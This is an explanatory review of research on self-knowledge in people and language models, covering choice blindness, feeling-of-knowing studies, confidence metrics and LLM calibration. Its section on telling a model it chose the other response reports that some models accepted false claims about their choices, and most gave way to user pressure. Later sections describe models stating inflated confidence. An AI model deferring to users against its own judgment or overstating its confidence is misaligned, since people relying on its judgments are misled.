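Several of these studies hint that people notice more than they report. In the line-up study, average confidence in a choice fell from 69% to 44% when the experimenters showed a swapped result, but only from 71% to 66% when they showed the real one. Some of the students who said nothing must have become less sure, because even if the confidence of those who objected at once had dropped from the average to zero, the overall figure would have fallen by only about 13 points.

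When people don't report a swap, the false choice may still not have replaced the original in their memory. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then changed three of the ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People flagged 41% of the changes. When the experimenters later told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, people gave the altered number less than 3% of the time. They gave the exact original rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had flagged, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have been judging the faces afresh instead of remembering, but either way few had adopted the false rating as their own.

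In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 17% of the swaps at once, close to the 13% in the original experiment. But many more people mentioned the swaps when the experimenters asked only whether there had been any problems with the task, bringing the share who had reported one to 75%. Of the 12 who had reported a swap at once, seven let later ones pass without comment. Those seven already knew the computer could show them the wrong face, so at least some may have decided it was not worth mentioning again.

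The most direct challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which tried to measure noticing separately from reporting. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen in 30 rounds, eight of which were swaps. After each swap, participants looked at the picture they had not chosen for five seconds before giving their reasons, while a camera recorded the size of their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, explained the trick, and had them pick out the swaps from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

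People reported 56.4% of the swaps at once, and 92.1% when those they picked out afterwards are included. They picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time and wrongly picked out less than one unswapped pair each, so they were not just guessing. Perhaps the best evidence is that 30 of the 41 people brought up the changes in reply to the open question, before the experimenters had revealed anything.

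Participants gave ordinary reasons for staying silent about swaps. Many of those who reported only some swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", then gave reasons for the picture anyway.

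Pupils widened about as much on swaps that people did not report as on those they did. This shows that people registered the mismatch in some way, but not that they were aware of it. In 2023 Pärnamets and colleagues had found similar widening on unreported swaps and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues' first experiment provides better evidence of awareness, because people could later identify most of the swaps they had not reported.

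They had much less success with faces, the material of the classic study. In the second experiment, 23 people reported 60% of swaps at once, but in a later memory test they identified only 20 of the 68 that they had clearly left unreported. The 20 is probably an undercount, because people also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had reported aloud. Still, they may simply have missed many of the face swaps.

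| Material | Study | Swaps reported at once | Reported or identified by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards | Johansson and colleagues | 13% | at most 26% |
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues | 49% | 50% |
| Line-up choices | Sagana and colleagues | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs on a screen | Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 92% |
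| Faces on a screen | Grassi and colleagues | 60% | 72% |

The evidence of hidden detection, which Grassi and colleagues call conclusive, is strong for memorable pictures on a computer screen, but several features of the design favoured detection. Eight swaps gave people repeated chances to become suspicious, and only 10 of the 41 reported the first one at once. The experimenters explained the trick before the memory test, so participants could have remembered preferring one picture and explaining the other, and only then realised that the two did not match. The groups were also small. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly referred to the original picture, whereas Johansson and colleagues classed such swaps as undetected and treated the explanations as containing traces of the original choice.

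Defenders of choice blindness also have evidence against the idea that many participants notice a swap but don't report it. Hall and colleagues told participants that they had no moral agenda and would not judge anyone's answers, and a survey lets people correct an answer easily without accusing anyone. Defenders also doubt that people who acted surprised when they learned of the trick had already noticed it. Sauerland and colleagues found that adolescents with a stronger need for approval were no less likely to report a swap. This is evidence against one motive for silence, but people might also stay silent because they think they hit the wrong key, which need for approval wouldn't explain.

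The original 13% therefore measures how often people reported a swap, and nobody knows how much more often they noticed one. The difference is crucial for a benchmark of self-knowledge, because people who accept a swap may or may not be confabulating. Someone who never registers the mismatch and invents a reason is confabulating, but someone who recognises the wrong picture and plays along knows what they chose and knows they are making up the reason. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment said they had given reasons for the picture shown.

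A person may also change their mind. One participant said that the two pictures looked similar but the one on the screen was more vivid, which may have truly described their new preference. Taya and colleagues found that swaps do shift preferences for a while. Later in the same session, people rated the faces they had chosen only a little above the ones they had rejected if the computer had swapped them, and further above if it had not. About two weeks later, this difference between swapped and unswapped pairs had disappeared.

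### Annotators who judge AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of preference judgments used to train language models. Developers often pay annotators to read two AI responses and mark the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each. For four of the pairs, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

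The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One preferred a response saying that Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which called Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

That example is less typical than the 91% suggests. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which response they fitted, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% drew on the swapped-in response. Another 34.5% fitted the annotator's original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it". The remaining 9% were the detected swaps. Grassi and colleagues' more generous rule would have counted some of the justifications that fitted the original choice as reports, which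 could have raised the detection rate from 9% to as much as 43.5%.

Some of these people may not have looked closely at the page, or may have kept describing what they remembered. Nine annotators described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had reported none of the swaps when they happened. Their preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

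Wu worries that unstable preferences will damage the reward model, and tested this by swapping the labels in a large set of human comparisons before training two small reward models on them. Such models usually follow a formula much like the one Morris and colleagues used for choices between homes. If r is the score a response gets, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

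P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The difference between the two scores, called the margin, shows how strongly the model expects people to prefer A. If people prefer A nine times out of ten, the best-fitting margin is about 2.2. If someone then swaps 30% of the labels at random, A wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons and the margin drops to about 0.7. A still scores higher, so the model gets the order right.

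This is roughly what Wu found. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller reward model's average margin, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Swapping labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than swapping them on the clearest 30%, and people are least likely to catch a swapped choice when the options are close.

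Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to the same prompt. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen response was inevitably no better than a random one, because the labels then contained no information about what people prefer. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have mistakenly seen improvement.

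These results are about noisy labels in general and are only loosely connected to choice blindness. The annotators in Wu's first experiment had already chosen when the page swapped the responses, so missing a swap did not corrupt any label. Ordinary annotation does not involve swaps. To find out how many real labels are unstable, a researcher would have to ask annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

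### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Some developers use language models instead of people to compare responses, so Wu tried a version of the trick on fifteen models from 2024 and 2025. Each model read 200 pairs of responses, named the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then misstated the model's choice, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Wu counted the model as accepting the false claim if it agreed and defended the response it had rejected.

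Nine of the fifteen models accepted at most 1.5% of the false claims, and the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33%. A model that accepted one could contradict itself as thoroughly as any human participant. For example, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same response as focused and clear.

In a second version, the models' first reply named the preferred response without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the false claim against their own earlier text. But R1 was an extreme case, since acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still rejected nearly every false claim.

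Wu also tested social pressure by having the user correctly identify the model's choice but say that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models, excluding two whose prompts contained a false claim about the choice because of a coding error. Giving way here is not choice blindness, since a model can defer to the user without losing track of its choice. But this high rate makes acceptance in the calm version harder to interpret. A model that goes along with "Great, so you preferred Response A" may have lost track of its choice or may just be agreeing with the user, much as some of Grassi and colleagues' participants played along with the experiment.

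The rates of catching the false claim are just as hard to interpret. Nine models rejected at least 98.5% of false claims, while Wu's annotators reported only 9% of swaps, but the two tasks differed. The annotators had to rely on memory, and the page in front of them supported the false claim, whereas the models had a complete and accurate transcript that contradicted it. Even in the version without reasons, the transcript contained the model's choice. A model could therefore catch the error without knowing anything about itself that is not in the text, either by looking up a single letter or by rereading the two responses and arriving at the same preference.

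Editing the transcript so that the model appears to have chosen the other response would match the card trick more closely. The model would then have no record of its original choice. If it objected, it would probably be because it had judged the pair again and disagreed with the choice attributed to it. That would be evidence of a stable preference but not of memory. A fair comparison also needs a second model to act as an outside observer, which reads the same transcript and is asked to judge whether the first model made that choice. Wu's experiment had no such observer, so even a perfect score would not have shown privileged access.

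## Feeling of knowing and confidence in people

Experimenters can check people's claims about what they know more easily than their explanations of their choices, because they can test what people know. People make such claims even when they can't recall the answer. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure they could pick it out of a list. Psychologists call this judgement a feeling of knowing, and they have measured its accuracy since the 1960s.

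### Hart's recall-judge-recognise test

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard test. The experimenter asks general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system, and keeps the ones the person fails to answer correctly. For each of these, the person predicts whether they would recognise the right answer, then takes a multiple-choice test with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. If the feeling of knowing is accurate, people should recognise a larger share of the answers they expected to recognise than of those they didn't.

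Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling of knowing was a relatively accurate guide to what was in memory. By 1984, when Nelson, Gerler and Narens published *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, researchers had used versions of the test in dozens of experiments. They had tested children and older adults, on material that included nonsense syllables, capital cities, and the names of famous people and personal acquaintances. Accuracy was usually "reliably above chance but far from perfect".

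Nelson and colleagues suspected that the multiple-choice test partly explained why the feeling of knowing was an imperfect predictor, since people can guess correctly or eliminate the wrong options without recognising the right one. They therefore also tried a test with no wrong options, flashing the correct answer on a screen for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, but the correlation was only −0.16. The feeling also predicted which answers they would relearn after a brief look.

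Nelson and Narens (1990) recommend using people's reports about their own minds as data while treating the people as imperfect reporters. The researcher then has to decide how to measure the imperfection.

### Scoring a confidence judgement

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two ways confidence can be accurate. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A person can do well on either and badly on the other.

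Suppose a woman fails to recall 100 answers, says which ones she would know if she saw them, and then takes a recognition test:

| | Recognised | Not recognised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged "known" | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Judged "unknown" | 16 | 24 | 40 |

She recognised 60% of the answers she judged "known" and 40% of the others, so her feeling of knowing has some value. The most common way to put a number on it is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. To calculate gamma, pair every answer she recognised with every answer she did not. In 36 × 24 = 864 of these pairs, she had judged the recognised answer "known" and the other "unknown", which is the right order. In 24 × 16 = 384 pairs she had them the wrong way round. Gamma is the difference between these counts divided by their sum:

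γ = (36×24 − 24×16) / (36×24 + 24×16) = 480 / 1,248 ≈ 0.38

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the feeling of knowing does not predict recognition. A gamma of 0.38 means that when she judged two answers differently and recognised only one, 69% of the time her feeling of knowing was stronger for the one she recognised.

Gamma leaves out ties, the pairs in which she judged both answers the same way, and these make up half of her 2,496 pairs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with each tie counted as half right. Her AUC is about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

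Guessing affects gamma too. Suppose the test had four options, and she truly recognised only 28 of the "known" answers and 8 of the "unknown" ones. If she guessed the rest and got a quarter right, she would end up with the 36 and 16 in the table. Without the guesses, her gamma would be 0.56. With eight options instead of four, it would be about 0.45. Her memory and her feelings are the same in all three cases. According to *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008), gamma became the standard index in research on people's predictions of what they will remember largely because of a 1984 review by Thomas Nelson. Vuorre and Metcalfe note that he recommended it partly because he thought it was independent of task performance. The guessing example suggests that gamma is independent of performance only for some kinds of test.

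Gamma also disregards how confident the person says they are, as long as the order stays the same. Suppose "known" means 80% confident and "unknown" means 20%. The woman was right 60% and 40% of the time, so she was 20 points off in both groups. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives her mean calibration error:

0.6 × |0.80 − 0.60| + 0.4 × |0.20 − 0.40| = 0.20

Computer scientists use the same calculation, usually with more groups, and call the result expected calibration error. Overconfidence is a different measure, average confidence minus average accuracy. Her average confidence was 56% and she recognised 52% of the answers, so she was overconfident by only four points. She overestimated how many of the "known" answers she would recognise and underestimated how many of the "unknown" ones, and the two errors almost cancelled out.

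Calibration error, unlike gamma, doesn't measure whether she was more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. If she had said "52%" every time, her calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used her confidence to decide which answers to trust.

Both measures make it hard to compare people who differ in how well they do the task itself. Signal detection theory offers a way to take task performance into account. Imagine a test in which someone has to say whether each word was on a list they studied. Their performance is

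d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of studied words that participants call studied, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new words they call studied. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. This calculation does not measure confidence.

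Meta-d′ measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. An ideal observer's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each answer, and meta-d′ is the d′ at which such an observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers equally well. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, so a person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5.

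Meta-d′ tends to rise when the task gets easier, so researchers divide it by d′. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, and it depends on the bell-curve model being roughly right. It can exceed 1 if people realise their mistakes after answering. It also doesn't measure calibration, so someone could have perfect efficiency while being far too confident about everything. The table of 100 answers can't give an efficiency score because it doesn't record how well she told one kind of item from another in the underlying task.

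### What the feeling rests on

Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to the directory of a computer disk, which shows that a file exists without anyone opening it. With such a monitor, a person could keep searching for an answer that was there and give up on one that wasn't. It would also explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate. Rival theories hold that people infer what they know from clues, but disagree about which clues matter.

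One possible basis for the feeling of knowing is the familiarity of the question. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that tested this against direct access, the idea that people detect the answer itself in memory. People rated words for pleasantness, then took a memory test on word pairs, each made up of a cue and an answer. They felt more confident of recognising the answer if they had already rated the cue, but having rated the answer did not change their feeling of knowing. If people had direct access, rating the answer should have affected that feeling more than rating the cue.

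Hanczakowski and colleagues found that a familiar background can strengthen the feeling of knowing. In their first experiment, 42 students studied word pairs printed over photographs of landscapes, buildings and animals. When they later failed to recall an answer, they had a stronger feeling of knowing if the cue appeared over a photograph they had seen before, even if they had seen it with a different pair. The familiar photographs did not make the feeling more accurate.

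Koriat's own theory is that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind while they search for it. To test this, he showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. The students then spent 18 seconds naming colours, reported any letters they could remember, and judged their chances of picking out the string from eight options. On average, they put their chances at 18% when they reported no letters and 88% when they reported four.

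Among trials with the same number of correct letters, students had a stronger feeling of knowing when they had also reported more incorrect letters, though they were less likely to recognise the string. Their feelings still predicted recognition fairly well, with a gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the letters they reported were correct. On this account, the feeling predicts recognition because most of what comes to mind is right, so people don't need to detect whether each clue is right.

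The feeling of knowing should therefore fail when what comes to mind is mostly wrong. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, including many that tend to attract wrong answers. For example, 14 students named someone as the first Roman emperor, and none said Augustus. Gamma was 0.69 on questions where most of the answers offered were correct, and −0.05 on the deceptive questions, where most were wrong.

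This analysis risks circularity because the same students' answers determined which questions counted as deceptive. Koriat therefore repeated it using only the cases where a student had offered no answer. Gamma was then 0.50 for the ordinary questions and still −0.05 for the deceptive ones. This is probably the best evidence against a monitor that can find Augustus in memory, because such a monitor would not be misled by Julius Caesar.

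Students felt more certain after giving a right answer (95%) than after giving a wrong one (84%), which a defender of direct access could cite as support. Koriat suggests instead that right answers come to mind more easily and that people take ease as a sign of correctness. His letter-string experiments had found that people retrieved correct information faster.

Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* that Koriat's students reported their letters before judging what they knew, so they may have judged what they knew by counting them. Norman's team reversed the order. After failing to answer a question, people rated their feeling of knowing and then wrote down anything related that they knew. If the question asked for a cyclist's name, they might write that he came from Texas.

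The feeling of knowing still rose with the amount of correct information, but wrong information mattered less than Koriat's theory predicts. One wrong item raised the feeling, and further wrong items had no effect. The feeling predicted recognition only when people could write down something correct, with an AUC of 0.59 in those cases and 0.51 in the rest. This suggests that people have some sense of which clues are good. It does little to support the monitor theory, because a monitor should also work when nothing correct comes to mind.

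Familiarity and partial information can both contribute to a feeling of knowing. Norman and colleagues cite a model in which the familiarity of the question quickly produces an initial feeling, which then changes as the person retrieves more information from memory.

### Before and after answering

The accuracy of feeling-of-knowing judgements about general knowledge varies widely between studies. Koriat's 36 students had an overall gamma of 0.49, but he asked for a judgement on every question, including those they had already answered correctly. For questions they had not answered, gamma was 0.39. Nelson, Gerler and Narens used only questions that students had failed to answer, and found a gamma of 0.29 on a four-option test. Norman's volunteers had an overall AUC of just 0.55. Their questions were hard, and they recognised only 34% of the answers they had failed to recall, compared with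 the 25% expected from guessing.

People generally judge an answer more accurately after giving it than before. Chua and Solinger (2015), in *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, tested this with faces. Their 66 participants studied faces paired with scenes, then saw a scene again and rated how likely they were to recognise the face that went with it. They then picked one of three faces and rated their confidence in the choice. They had studied all three faces, so they could not pick the right one just because it looked familiar. Participants' confidence ratings after choosing were more accurate than their earlier predictions.

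Both ratings concerned the same choice, so they can be compared directly. But the prediction influenced the later rating, as did the time people had spent looking at the face they chose, whether or not it was the right one. People seem to gain useful evidence from answering, but also to become more confident for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

*Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments* (Irak, Soylu and Yavuz, 2023) reports efficiency scores for 82 people who did two memory tasks, one on word pairs they had learned and one on general knowledge. They tried to recall each answer, rated their confidence in what they had recalled, and then predicted whether they would recognise the correct answer.

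| | Word pairs | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the recognition test | 89% | 43% |
| Efficiency of predictions about recognition | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Efficiency of confidence in recalled answers | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Overconfidence in predictions about recognition | −27 points | +15 points |
| Overconfidence in recalled answers | +16 points | +17 points |

Confidence in an answer already given was more efficient in both tasks, but the two ratings concerned different tests, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. The apparent advantage of word pairs over general knowledge was not statistically significant. Irak and colleagues also found no significant correlation between people's efficiency scores in the two tasks. On this evidence, a researcher could not assume that someone's efficiency with word pairs held for general knowledge.

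### Overconfidence depends on the questions

Much of the evidence supports people's reputation for overconfidence. When Koriat's students felt most sure about the general-knowledge questions, they put their chances of recognising the answer at 96% on average, but they recognised only 68%. Most of this overconfidence came from the deceptive questions, where their strongest feelings averaged 94% and they recognised 31%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the ordinary questions, they were close to perfectly calibrated.

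People showed no general overconfidence about the letter strings, possibly because nobody has misleading prior beliefs about FKDR. In the study by Irak and colleagues, the same people who overestimated their general knowledge underestimated by 27 points how many word pairs they would recognise. The recognition test for word pairs was easy and the one for general knowledge was hard, but people's expectations differed less between the two tests than their scores did.

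An experimenter can therefore make people look overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident by choosing different questions. The overconfidence is still real, since the students were wrong about their chances of answering the Roman emperor question correctly. But a finding that people are overconfident by 15 points applies to a particular set of questions, so it is a fair benchmark only for a model that answers the same ones.

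Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence can be the best strategy when some mistakes do more harm than others. They also cite evidence that feedback and training can improve both calibration and sensitivity, so an untrained student's score is not the upper limit of what people can do.

### What an outsider could predict

Koriat concluded that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve. But their access to what they retrieve may be privileged. Someone who thinks of three correct letters knows something about her chances of remembering that nobody else knows unless she says the letters aloud.

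*The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) compared people's predictions about their own memory with other people's predictions about it. Each of 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted which of the missed answers they would recognise. An observer who had watched them try and a judge who knew almost nothing about them also predicted which of those answers they would recognise. People's own predictions were the most accurate, followed by the observers' and then the judges'.

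People's own predictions and their observers' predictions were both related to visible cues, namely whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they had searched before giving up, and how plausible any wrong answer was. The people still had an advantage, which suggests that they also used something the observers could not see. In Morris and colleagues' study, the people making decisions had a similar advantage over those who watched them choose.

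Other people's accuracy on a question can predict a person's memory performance better than that person's own feeling of knowing. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested 168 students on answers they had failed to recall. The students' own feelings of knowing predicted their later performance with an average gamma of 0.28. Predicting that students would do best on the questions that most other people had answered correctly raised gamma to 0.38. Other people's average feelings of knowing predicted performance poorly, with a gamma of 0.12.

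The students' judgements were mostly consistent. When the team asked some of them to repeat comparisons between questions, they gave the same answer 83% of the time, and they were almost perfectly consistent about questions they had ranked further apart. Even for those questions, the statistics predicted recognition better than the students' judgements did.

Each student's feelings of knowing contained some information specific to that student. Among questions of similar difficulty, where difficulty statistics barely predicted recognition (gamma 0.08), students could still predict which answers they would recognise (0.34). But they seem to have given too little weight to how hard a question was for everyone. Their feelings also matched other people's feelings (0.41) more closely than they matched their own later performance (0.28). Nisbett and Wilson had found a similar overlap between people's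 explanations of choices.

People predict what they know better than someone who watches them try to answer, but less well than a table showing how often other people knew each answer. Students don't normally have that table, so the result doesn't show that another person with the same information would know a student's mind better than the student does. It does show that a predictor can do well without access to the person's mind. Nelson and colleagues compare such a predictor to a medium who appears to read minds but is using base rates.

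They suggest that people might improve their predictions by accounting for the general difficulty of each question. It is unclear whether people know enough to do this. In another study they cite, students estimated how many of their peers would know the answers to 90 questions. For questions the students could not answer themselves, their estimates rose by only about a quarter of a point for every one-point rise in the true figure.

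## Confidence and knowing what one knows in language models

People can tell an experimenter how confident they are, or show it by what they do. A language model can also state its confidence, and it computes a probability for every word it might write next. Researchers can read those probabilities, ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The three methods often give different results.

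### Three measures of confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers can take the probability a model gives a token as its confidence in that answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 70%. This method works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the model spreads its probability over many ways of wording the same fact. Steyvers and Peters describe a way around this called p(true), in which researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

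Confidence can also be measured by how often repeated answers agree, which doesn't require access to these numbers. If a model names Canberra in 14 of 20 attempts, its confidence is again 70%. Steyvers and Peters point out that Koriat suggested something similar about people in 2012, that we feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Agreement is misleading when the same wrong answer keeps coming up.

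Most users see only a model's stated confidence, and a stated "95%" may not match the model's token probabilities. According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But chat models' stated percentages can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, according to a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues cited in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). One possible reason is that training on human preferences alters those probabilities, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*.

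Even the choice of rating scale affects the confidence that models state. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared several scales by their effect on metacognitive efficiency. Liu and colleagues report that more than three-quarters of the models' ratings on the usual scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values, and that a scale of 0 to 20 gave consistently higher efficiency. Efficiency for stated confidence ranged from about 0.62 to 0.92, while another study that used token probabilities found 0.85 to 1.05. People in Irak and colleagues' study scored 0.56 and 0.73 for answers they had recalled, but their tasks differed from the models', so these figures don't show that models judge themselves better.

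### From Kadavath to chat models

The usual starting point for this research is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). It introduced P(True), the probability that an answer the model has already given is true, and P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) likens P(IK) to a feeling of knowing. The two are close, but P(IK) covers every question, not just those the model has failed to answer, and concerns producing the answer instead of recognising it.

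Kadavath and colleagues found large models reasonably well calibrated overall. Later studies of chat models that state their confidence in words have been less encouraging. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training is part of the cause, because developers train models to give responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer responses that don't express uncertainty. Moran and Whiting describe a similar problem with training that rewards only correct answers. Both "I don't know" and a wrong answer score zero, so a confident guess can raise the model's score but not lower it.

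Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and mostly underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern, known as the hard–easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

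Michael and colleagues asked models to predict when someone of a given age and sex would die, then give the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Changing the range varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Across all ranges, the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, while the five models trained to reason at length averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy.

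Reasoning models were clearly better on this task, but it requires little self-knowledge. The chance that an 80-year-old man dies within a certain period is a fact about the population, and a model can calculate it from a memorized life table without assessing itself. One of the other question sets has a similar weakness, because models rated answers that the researchers supplied. Good calibration on either would show that a model handles probabilities well, which is useful, but not that it can judge what it knows.

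### People and models on the same task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. Both predicted the winners of American football games and of nine Oscars, and identified 20 rough sketches, as in Pictionary. They rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated how many they had got right. For the sketches, they also estimated their score beforehand. The last column of the table gives the AUC for the ratings of individual answers.

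| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football: 502 people | 60.6% | not asked | 58.7% | 0.52 |
| Football: ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | not asked | 67.1% | 0.55 |
| Football: Bard | 56.7% | not asked | 65.7% | 0.60 |
| Oscars, out of 9: 106 people | 3.65 | not asked | 4.29 | 0.58 |
| Oscars: ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | not asked | 5.83 | 0.75 |
| Oscars: Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | not asked | 6.13 | 0.58 |
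| Sketches, out of 20: 164 people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.74 |

The only clear difference in AUC is ChatGPT's advantage on the Oscars. Liu and colleagues' survey cites football as an example of models outdoing people, but Bard's lead there was not statistically significant. The Oscars result is fragile too, because ChatGPT predicted the same nine awards in all 15 runs, so a single surprise winner could have changed the result of every run.

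The best-known finding, that people adjust their confidence after a task and models do not, comes from the sketches. People's average error in estimating their own score fell from 2.95 sketches before the game to 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, yet afterwards estimated its score at above 14. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Trent Cash's example of people who predict a score of 18, get 15, and afterwards guess about 16. People's real adjustment was much smaller, though in the right direction.

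Neither people nor models saw their results before making the second estimate, apart from the correct answers to five practice sketches. People must therefore have adjusted their estimates based on how the guessing had gone, perhaps on how easily each guess came to mind. Cash and colleagues think models have no way of sensing that ease. ChatGPT nevertheless ranked its guesses well, although it expected far too many to be right. Its ratings of individual sketches were about as informative as people's, and it tended to be confident about the same words as they were (a correlation of 0.88).

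These chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, but Liu and colleagues describe similar results from other studies. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their success on a task better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with the task. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other, the models' confidence rose as the debate went on, and both sides could be highly confident of winning.

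Yoshizawa and colleagues asked 87 people general-knowledge questions about Japan in three formats, and asked GPT-4 the same questions 87 times. Open-ended questions were the hardest for both.

| | Two choices | Four choices | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 73% | 73% | 52% |
| People: confidence | 72% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4: correct | 87% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4: confidence | 95% | 97% | 93% |

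From the two-choice to the open-ended format, people's accuracy fell by 21 points and their confidence by 16, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 points and its confidence by only 2. Yoshizawa and colleagues also report that people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better and more consistently than GPT-4's did. They emphasize that more accurate people were more confident, while more accurate runs of GPT-4 were not. This is weaker evidence, because repeated runs of one model scored almost the same, leaving little variation in accuracy to compare with confidence.

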